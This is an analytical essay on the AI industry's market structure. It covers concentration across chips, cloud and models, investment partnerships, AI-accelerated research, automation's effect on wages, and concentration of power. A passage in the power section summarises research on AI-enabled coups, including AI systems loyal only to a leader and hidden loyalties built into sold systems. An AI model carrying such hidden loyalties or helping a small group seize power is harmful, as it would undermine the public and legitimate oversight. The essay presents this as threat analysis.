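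Rules of this kind seem worth adopting before anyone knows how the market will turn out. If it stays competitive, they will have been a fairly small burden, whereas years of exclusive contracts and customer habits are hard to undo. The ban on exclusive deals for Google's Gemini, for example, took effect while rival chatbots were still growing.

More competition can also make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek warned that rivalry could push developers to release models too quickly and spend less on safety research, and that a single firm would have more reason to take care. But if most of the economy relied on one model, a flaw in it could cause failures across the economy at once.

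### Search in 1999 or a lasting oligopoly?

In 1999 Google was a small newcomer among half a dozen search engines, and few people expected one of them to end up with 90 percent of the market. The AI market of 2026 also has many newcomers, but three companies already account for about nine-tenths of usage.

Leading AI companies have less protection from competitors than Google came to have in search. Their models differ more from one another than search engines do, each new generation gives rivals another chance to catch up, and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for older capabilities. An oligopoly of perhaps three to five companies therefore looks more likely than a single winner, unless AI becomes good enough at improving itself to let the leader pull away. The evidence covers only about four years, so nobody can yet say whether the same companies will continue to lead.

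An oligopoly might not make its members as profitable as Google. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future where AI companies have enormous revenue but very thin margins, because competition forces them to pass most of the benefits on to customers. They think such companies could still be immensely powerful. But three firms that no longer feared newcomers might stop cutting prices, even without agreeing to.

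Several developments would help to show which way the market is going:

| | Towards a single winner | Towards a lasting oligopoly |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a better model | Most customers stay with the leader | Many customers switch within months |
| Developers leave the frontier | One after another, until one is left | A few leave and the rest stay |
| Prices for the best models | Rise as rivals leave | Cover research costs but remain under pressure |
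| Lead over open-weight models | Grows from months to years | Stays at some months |

How customers respond to a better rival is probably the most useful of these, because it distinguishes a company that leads on quality from one that would keep its customers anyway. The early evidence is mixed. In late 2024 OpenAI was still far ahead in users and revenue although rival models were almost as good, which suggests that habit and an early start were already helping it. Yet by March 2026 Anthropic was catching up in revenue, which would have been very difficult if most paying customers had been unwilling to switch.

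## Chips, cloud computing and the established firms in AI

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers but depend on many of the same suppliers. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract, the application passes the request to one of OpenAI's models, which runs in a data centre rented from a cloud company such as Microsoft. Nvidia designs most of the chips there but has no factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC uses machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

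*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) gives market shares for applications and models. The cloud share comes from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), the chip design share from *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* (Voronoi), and the factory share from *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026). ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines.

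| Stage | Leading firm | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programming tools | Anthropic | 54 percent | Published April 2026 |
| Models that businesses build into software | Anthropic | 32 percent of usage | Published April 2026 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | 26 percent of spending | Third quarter of 2026 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 65.5 percent of computing capacity shipped | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
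| Chip factories that work to order | TSMC | 72.5 percent of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100 percent | 2026 |

The share for models is the least reliable. It matches a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is lowest in cloud computing, at about 1,350, and rises towards the start of the supply chain. The five chip designers that Voronoi counts have an HHI of about 4,800. In chip manufacturing, TSMC's share alone contributes 5,256 points to the index.

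Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on which chips are counted. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, but Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) put it at about 90 percent of the market for AI chips. The lower figure probably includes chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. Leaving those chips out of Voronoi's figures raises Nvidia's share from 65.5 to 89 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that wants to buy chips outright, and the lower one is a better measure of how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia chips.

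### Why the suppliers are so concentrated

ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing EUV machines, and it sells only a few dozen a year. A rival that spent the same amount and sold ten a year for a decade would have to recover €60 million in development costs on each machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips.

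TSMC's main advantage is learning by doing. If processing a silicon wafer that holds 60 large chips costs $20,000, an experienced factory where 80 percent of the chips work pays $417 for each good one. A newcomer where only 50 percent work pays $667, so it wins fewer orders and gets less practice. TSMC's market share was 62 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*, and 70.2 percent a year later, according to Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025). Samsung, in second place, fell from 11.5 percent in 2024 to 5.9 percent in 2026.

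Intel and Samsung nevertheless beat TSMC to market with the newest generation of chips in early 2026, as TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes. Both started with chips of their own design, so their lead does not show that they can make other companies' chips cheaply and in large numbers. TSMC also has the advantage of designing no chips itself, so its customers don't have to buy from a competitor.

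CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write code for Nvidia's chips, helps protect the company from competitors because that code must be changed before it runs on other firms' chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that Nvidia's chips still dominate mentions in research papers, although mentions of rival AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year. Mentions of Google's chips fell 7 percent even though Google is Nvidia's largest challenger, so research papers are a poor guide to which chips big companies use.

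Nvidia's profits are better evidence of market power than its market share. In the quarter to October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8 percent and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its prices were about four times its direct costs. In the earlier software example, a high markup only covered development costs, but Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit.

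Some of that profit may come from scarcity. TrendForce reported that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity on two advanced generations of chips, and sold-out products can sell well above cost even when several firms compete. But Nvidia also adds to the scarcity its rivals face by reserving capacity they then can't use. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

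### Customers that design their own chips

A company that spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia's chips pays about $15 billion more than they cost to make, so it can afford to design its own chips and rewrite its software for them. A company that spends $20 million pays about $15 million above cost, which would not cover a chip design team. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia much better against losing small customers than against losing large ones. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies provided around half of the revenue from Nvidia's main AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

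Google has gone furthest in developing its own chips, which made up about 22 percent of the capacity in Voronoi's count for late 2025, compared with 5 percent each for AMD and Amazon and 3 percent for China's Huawei. Google and Amazon now sell their chips to other companies too. OpenAI is developing its own chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom, and about 150 start-ups are working on more than 200 designs, according to Huxiu.

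The challengers are still far behind in sales. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in a recent quarter, while Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training models to running them, which once seemed the more promising opening for rivals. TSMC also makes the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design, so if these firms take customers from Nvidia, chip design becomes less concentrated but everyone still depends on TSMC and ASML.

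### Who pays for the data centres

The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By comparison, customers worldwide were spending about $670 billion a year on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026. These firms can invest this much because search, advertising, shopping and office software still earn them large profits.

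Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Concentration in the cloud market changed little. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61 percent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 percent two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their share was back at 61 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Meta's capacity mostly serves its own products, which may explain part of the difference.

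AI developers mostly rent their computing power, often on multi-year contracts. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon. These contracts totaled about 45 times OpenAI's revenue that year, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing very fast or raises much more money. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft in November 2025. By August 2026 it had also signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from companies other than Nvidia, according to Huxiu.

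Even so, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) points out that the leading developers did not use most of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. It also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of that computing power could grow quickly over the next few years.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received equity or a share of revenue, certain rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's other deals, and access to confidential technical and business information. The developers received money and discounted computing, but had to spend much of the money with the company that had invested it. The staff warned that these terms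 could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for their competitors to get computing power and engineers.

Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, describe one view of such partnerships, which is that they achieve what an acquisition would without a formal purchase. The terms have since become less exclusive:

| Partnership | In January 2025 | Later changes |
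|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right to match other offers | Microsoft gave up the right to match offers in October 2025. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of revenue when Microsoft hosts its models |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon had invested $8 billion and was Anthropic's main cloud supplier | Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as well |
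| Google and Anthropic | Google had invested about $3 billion | Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No investment | Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is the source for the change in OpenAI's revenue share. These partnerships now look less like acquisitions than they did in 2023, because a subsidiary could not normally take money and computing from its parent's main competitors. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

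### When investment comes back as sales

An investment is circular when the recipient spends the money on the investor's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia then reports $10 billion in sales and has spent about $2.5 billion on a stake that would cost an outside investor $10 billion.

Nvidia gets this bargain only if it could not have sold the chips to someone else. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, Nvidia has given up that cash and so paid full price for the stake. It may still want the deal, because a developer that can afford its own chips makes Nvidia less dependent on a few cloud companies.

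A supplier that finances its customers risks mistaking its own money for demand. In the late 1990s Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to young telecoms companies so that they could buy its products, and it lost both the loans and the customers when they failed. In September 2025 Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The two companies settled on $30 billion in February 2026, about 25% of Nvidia's current quarterly sales.

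Nvidia's own investments therefore account for only a small part of its sales. Its indirect exposure is larger and harder to measure. Cloud companies buy most of Nvidia's chips, partly to rent them to OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with money that cloud companies invested in them.

### Could suppliers shut out their rivals?

A firm that sells an essential input may also compete with its own customers. Foreclosure means worsening their access to the input in order to take business from them. The firm could do this by charging them more, or by giving them slower service, stricter limits or an older model.

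Competition between model developers protects the firms that build on their models. Suppose a developer earns $8 a month from each user of an independent programming tool that runs on its model, and $15 a month from each user of its own competing tool. If it slows the independent tool's access to the model and 100 users leave, it loses $800 a month. If 60 of them switch to the developer's tool, it gains $900, for a net gain of $100. If only 50 switch, because the rest choose tools built on other companies' models, it gains $750, for a net loss of $50, and would have earned more by treating the independent tool fairly.

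Besanson turns this trade-off into a formal model. It assumes that a single supplier sells access to identical rivals, that users choose among applications by quality and price, and that fewer rivals enter if they receive worse service. An application's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the model and partly on the effort of the company that built it. The difference between the service the supplier gives itself and the service it gives rivals is

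gap = {α × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] − p × ρ × η ÷ q} ÷ γ

The first part is the gain from winning users. It grows with α, the part of quality that comes from the model, and with m, the supplier's margin on its own application. The supplier's application has a share s of users and each rival has a share r. The second part is the revenue lost when rivals stay away. It depends on p, the price of access; ρ, the chance that a rival enters; η, how strongly entry responds to quality; and q, the quality rivals receive. γ measures how quickly better service becomes expensive.

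Besanson applies the model to four companies and finds the strongest incentive at Google, with a gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by OpenAI at 0.20. But the paper's own inputs can't produce a gap of 0.27 for Google. In the model, the quality the supplier gives itself is α × m × s × (1 − s) ÷ γ. With the paper's values for Google, this is 0.8 × 0.4 × s × (1 − s), which is never more than 0.08. Besanson presents the results as a rough comparison of risks, not as estimates. Even the ranking deserves little weight, but the trade-off itself does not depend on these numbers.

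In April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own programming tool over others that use its models, but nobody had systematically measured differences in service. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse shortly before its successor came out. Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power elsewhere, and an ordinary shortage would have looked much the same to users.

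Open restrictions are easier to find than secret ones. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. Anthropic said it was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. The episode shows that a developer will limit a competitor's access, but not that it secretly gives its customers worse service.

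Developers can also withhold their best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to shut out competitors. Smaller security firms without access were still at a disadvantage.

Owning several stages can also benefit customers. Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin when it uses its own chips, and competition may force it to pass on some of the saving. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. The purchase could make those models easier to run, or it could favour Nvidia's chips over AMD's.

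### New leaders and recovered ones

AI has brought new firms into the top rank. Nvidia, founded in 1993 to make graphics chips, became the most valuable company in the world, while Intel, once far ahead of it, has had little success with AI chips. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, overtook Google in AI models.

Newcomers have even entered cloud computing. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, joined the ten largest cloud providers after starting from almost nothing two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. SpaceX and Anthropic followed in 2026. But together the three had only 7 percent of the market, and Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and some would merge.

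Google shows how an established firm can recover. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. According to Epoch AI, by the end of that year Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company, mainly because of its own chips. Its cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, double the figure a year earlier. Google had been designing chips for a decade and could pay for data centres out of its search profits, advantages no start-up had.

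Microsoft's experience suggests that an established firm's existing customers may not buy its AI products. Microsoft has 450 million paid business seats for its office software, but in early 2026 customers also paid for its AI assistant, Copilot, on only 15 million of them, or about 3 percent. Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent in six months, and Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot.

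On balance, AI seems to have strengthened the largest established firms as a group, but less than their spending suggests. They own most of the computing power and large stakes in the newcomers, but they did not keep new firms from leading in chips and models. IBM was in a similar position in the mid-1980s, when it owned about a fifth of Intel and Intel's processors were helping other companies take over the PC market. It had sold its stake by 1987 and missed most of the gains. Amazon and Google could do much better from Anthropic than IBM did from Intel if they keep their shares.

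## Would more advanced AI concentrate wealth and power further?

The largest technology firms have so far profited from AI in familiar ways, mainly by renting out computers and owning shares in newcomers. More capable AI could have effects that no earlier product had, because it might do the work of researchers, employees and officials. The argument that it would concentrate wealth and power much further has four premises:

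1. AI that does AI research lets the leading developer widen its lead.
2. AI replaces workers, so income moves from wages to the owners of capital.
3. Those owners keep most of the gains.
4. Wealth turns into power more easily when its holders need fewer soldiers, officials and employees.

Some of these could be true without the others. If AI replaced most workers but ten companies sold equally good models, shareholders would gain at workers' expense, but no company would dominate. If one company pulled far ahead while people kept their jobs, its position would resemble Google's in search, on a larger scale.

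### Does AI help the leader pull away?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that came next)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

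In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, and conceded that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

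METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

AI may not have caused this speed-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation well. METR's own estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, and two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching break, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan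 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR found a less clear acceleration in the losses Anthropic published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

More direct evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, whose models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers for this to be true. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each had contributed half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes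 both experiments and people, so in a simple model

research output = √(computing power for experiments × effective labour)

Tripling research output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, which she raises to about ten because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

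These estimates are hard to reconcile with data from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. One forecast implied that the best models could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam's figures, based on the companies' own records, were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

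An unreliable assistant can still speed up research. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). If a researcher spends 20 minutes checking the agent's attempt at a three-hour task and redoes the failures, the average task would have taken 159 minutes in March and 117 in October. That speedup is far less than tenfold, but the calculation leaves out researchers' ability to run many agents at once.

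Faster research widens a company's lead only if its rivals don't speed up too. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods later, and its speed-up let it catch up with the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the two shared first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in October 2026, with Google close behind.

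Open-weight models have kept up too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each one's release a proprietary model had first reached the same score:

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

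The delay between proprietary and open-weight models shows no upward trend, but the gap in their scores can grow even if the delay stays constant. In early December the best proprietary model scored 368 and the best open-weight model scored 337, a level the best proprietary models had passed three months earlier. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed at three months, the gap would grow from 31 points to about 62. The delay is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it is about twice as long in cybersecurity.

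Ideas could also spread more slowly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some methods also mainly help developers with enormous computing power. In a made-up example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient, so a small company that learned of it would gain little.

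Silicon Valley has no precedent for a product that does its maker's research. Learning by doing helped TSMC stay ahead, but its engineers still did the learning. Fairchild lost its lead because its engineers left and took what they knew with them. AI systems can't resign to start a competitor, so if they make most of the discoveries, leading companies would lose less knowledge through departures, which have been one of the main ways leaders lost their position. For now, human researchers still move between companies, and AI seems to have sped up work at several developers without putting one well ahead of the rest.

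### When machines can replace workers

Economists measure how easily capital, such as machines and software, can replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold:

| σ | Capital and labour are | Workers' share afterwards |
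|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements: more machines make workers scarcer | 94 percent |
| 1 | In between | 60 percent |
| 2 | Substitutes: machines do more of the work | 32 percent |

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. With σ at 2, output in this example grows to about 3.5 times its original level, so wages rise by 86 percent, while owners' income rises almost sixfold. But wages fall if machines can do everything a worker does at a falling price. Customers won't pay a translator $40 an hour for work that an AI does equally well for $5, unless they want a human translator.

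*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. The paper argues that he was probably wrong about the past, because tools lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove this limit because machines would no longer need workers.

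The rich would then pull ahead by saving more. Without wages, a family's wealth grows at its rate of return times the share of that return it saves. At a 10 percent return, a family that saves four-fifths of its return grows 8 percent richer each year, while one that saves a fifth grows 2 percent richer. If they start equal, the thriftier family is 17 times as rich after 50 years. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies.

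The economist Brian Albrecht examines two of its claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. He writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the argument depends on several things, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ and who really pays a tax. Wear matters a great deal for AI. If $100 of chips earns $30 a year but loses $25 of its value, the owner has only $5 left to spend or reinvest.

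Past evidence favours the critics on substitution. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey of research on the United States put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes them complements. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 in 2014, using data from many countries. But all such estimates are based on machines that could do only some of people's work, so they can't settle what would happen if machines could do nearly all of it.

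Wages might stay high even if only a small part of the work still requires people. If AI did nine-tenths of a lawyer's job for almost nothing, the lawyer could handle ten times as many cases, and clients would still have to pay for the remaining tenth. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, hopes for lasting demand for what people make, although he concedes in *AI and the Human Condition* that this could be wishful thinking. Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economists in this debate often rely on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

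The essay's logic seems sound if AI and robots can replace people at almost everything, but it depends heavily on that condition. Computers replaced many typists and clerks but left plenty of work that only people could do, so the history of Silicon Valley has no example of technology replacing human work in general. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the leading models could not yet automate even its own research and design work.

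### Would the owners keep the gains?

This premise has the most precedent, and the record is mixed. Innovators made enormous fortunes but kept only about 2 percent of the value they created, by Nordhaus's estimate, mostly because competition lowered prices. Competition is also lowering the price of AI models. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading proprietary one and cost 60 percent as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing fear that such cheap models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading developers' profits.

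Low prices help people who have money to spend. A free chatbot, however good, doesn't make up for losing a $60,000 salary. If wages fell far, Nordhaus's result would be much less reassuring, because even a small share of a vast gain could exceed what most people earned.

Governments could redistribute the gains through taxes. Suppose that out of every $100 of national income, workers receive $60, taxed at 30 percent, and owners receive $40, taxed at 15 percent. The government collects $24. If workers' income falls to $30 and owners' rises to $70, the government collects $19.50 at the same rates. Raising the tax on owners to about 21 percent would restore the $24. If AI also doubled total income, the government would collect $39 at the original rates.

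The sums are therefore manageable, and the obstacles are mostly political and legal. The United States now gets more than four-fifths of its federal revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, which depend heavily on wages, and it does not tax gains on shares until their owners sell. Capital can also move abroad, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large companies, but American companies later won an exemption from its main parts. But data centres are easier to tax than patents or brands, because a company can't move a data centre abroad by changing its paperwork.

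Public ownership would give people a share without a tax on each year's profit. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. But the stake would have to be very broad to pay people much. A tenth of Anthropic at its value after the first day of trading would be worth $175 billion, or about $515 for each American. If a fund paid out 4 percent of that a year, each person would get roughly $20.

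Savers can also buy AI shares themselves, but often only after the companies have grown large. Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that private ownership of the fastest-growing companies is already concentrating wealth. Anthropic was worth over a trillion dollars before ordinary investors could buy its shares on a stock exchange.

Donation pledges depend on the donors, who choose the causes and may face no penalty for changing their minds. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, a share worth about $130 billion after the first day of trading. Many of the American billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to give away at least half their fortunes, have since grown much richer.

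### Power that needs fewer people

Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI could remove this limit. Autonomous weapons would not disobey, and AI could watch a whole population without large numbers of informers. Amodei counted AI companies among those who might abuse such power. He also argued that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for people's work, so if people lost their jobs to AI, they might lose their bargaining power too.

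If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all of them go along is 0.004 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 percent. Real people influence one another, so refusals come in clusters, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A leader could staff the army and government with AI systems that obey only that leader, or a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems it sells to others. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy or cyberattacks. They recommend independent audits and rules against AI that serves one person's interests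 over the law.

People could lose influence without anyone planning to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil states do. Replacing staff with AI would be sensible for each company or ministry individually, but the combined loss of human influence could be hard to reverse.

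Employees in Silicon Valley have sometimes influenced major company decisions by protesting or threatening to leave. OpenAI's directors had to take Sam Altman back in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees protested. A company that ran mostly on AI would have few employees who could apply this kind of pressure. No technology company has yet been in that position, so the record contains no direct test of how much this would matter.

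The usual objection is that companies lack the police, courts and armies that governments have. The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. In early 2026 it sanctioned Anthropic for restricting military use of its models. Grogan (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026) sees the sanctions as the start of a wider assertion of state control and argues that open-weight models suit governments because no supplier can withdraw them. A government can also deny AI companies the electricity, chips and land they need.

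A government's ability to seize the leading AI company is a strong reason to doubt that the company will overpower it, at least for the next few years. It is a much weaker answer to the fear of concentrated power in general, because after a seizure the government would hold that power itself. Whether this would be safer depends on how well courts, elections and the legislature still restrained those in charge.

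### Models kept inside the company

A developer with a very capable model may decide not to sell it, either because it is dangerous or because it is more valuable for in-house research than as a product. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

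If the leading developer kept its best model private, comparisons of public models would understate its advantage. Raschka cautions that the developers may have reached their scores earlier with private models, and the large gains that Anthropic's staff report also came from internal models. Rivals learn less from a model they can't use, and lower prices don't help customers who can't buy it. Selected partners with access could also gain an advantage over their own competitors.

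AI developers have financial reasons to release their models. They have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and a model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing directly. As long as rivals are only a few months behind, a company that withholds a model also risks losing customers to whoever releases a similar one. Withholding would become easier if the company could profit from its model in other ways, such as by using it to design drugs or trade shares.

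Safety conflicts with spreading power more widely here. Releasing a model that finds security flaws helps attackers, but keeping it inside the company leaves a few executives with an ability nobody else has. Letting outside evaluators and several branches of government test internal models would reduce the secrecy without giving everyone access, though METR's redacted report shows that the public may learn little from such tests.

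### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption of rapid change behind most of these fears. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies must turn new methods into products and customers must then change how they work. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Hospitals, banks and courts will also adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law holds someone responsible.

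On this view, people keep control because much of their work shifts to directing and checking AI. Institutions have time to adapt, as they did with labour laws and safety rules in the industrial age. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would itself concentrate power, and would leave society more fragile if those few failed. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open-weight models in 2026 but decided against it. A ban would have removed the leading developers' cheapest competitors.

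Slow adoption also makes a short technical lead less valuable. If a hospital takes 18 months to approve an AI system and open-weight models are three months behind, anyone can download an equally good model long before the hospital starts using the one it chose. So the leader must win such customers through service and trust, and newcomers and older firms can compete on both.

The view that obstacles to adoption will slow AI's effects is weakest for the AI companies themselves, where those obstacles are fewest. Their researchers write software, can test most results quickly and need no regulator's approval to try a new tool. AI research could therefore speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. That would not replace most workers soon, but it could give one developer a large lead before governments had much experience with the technology.

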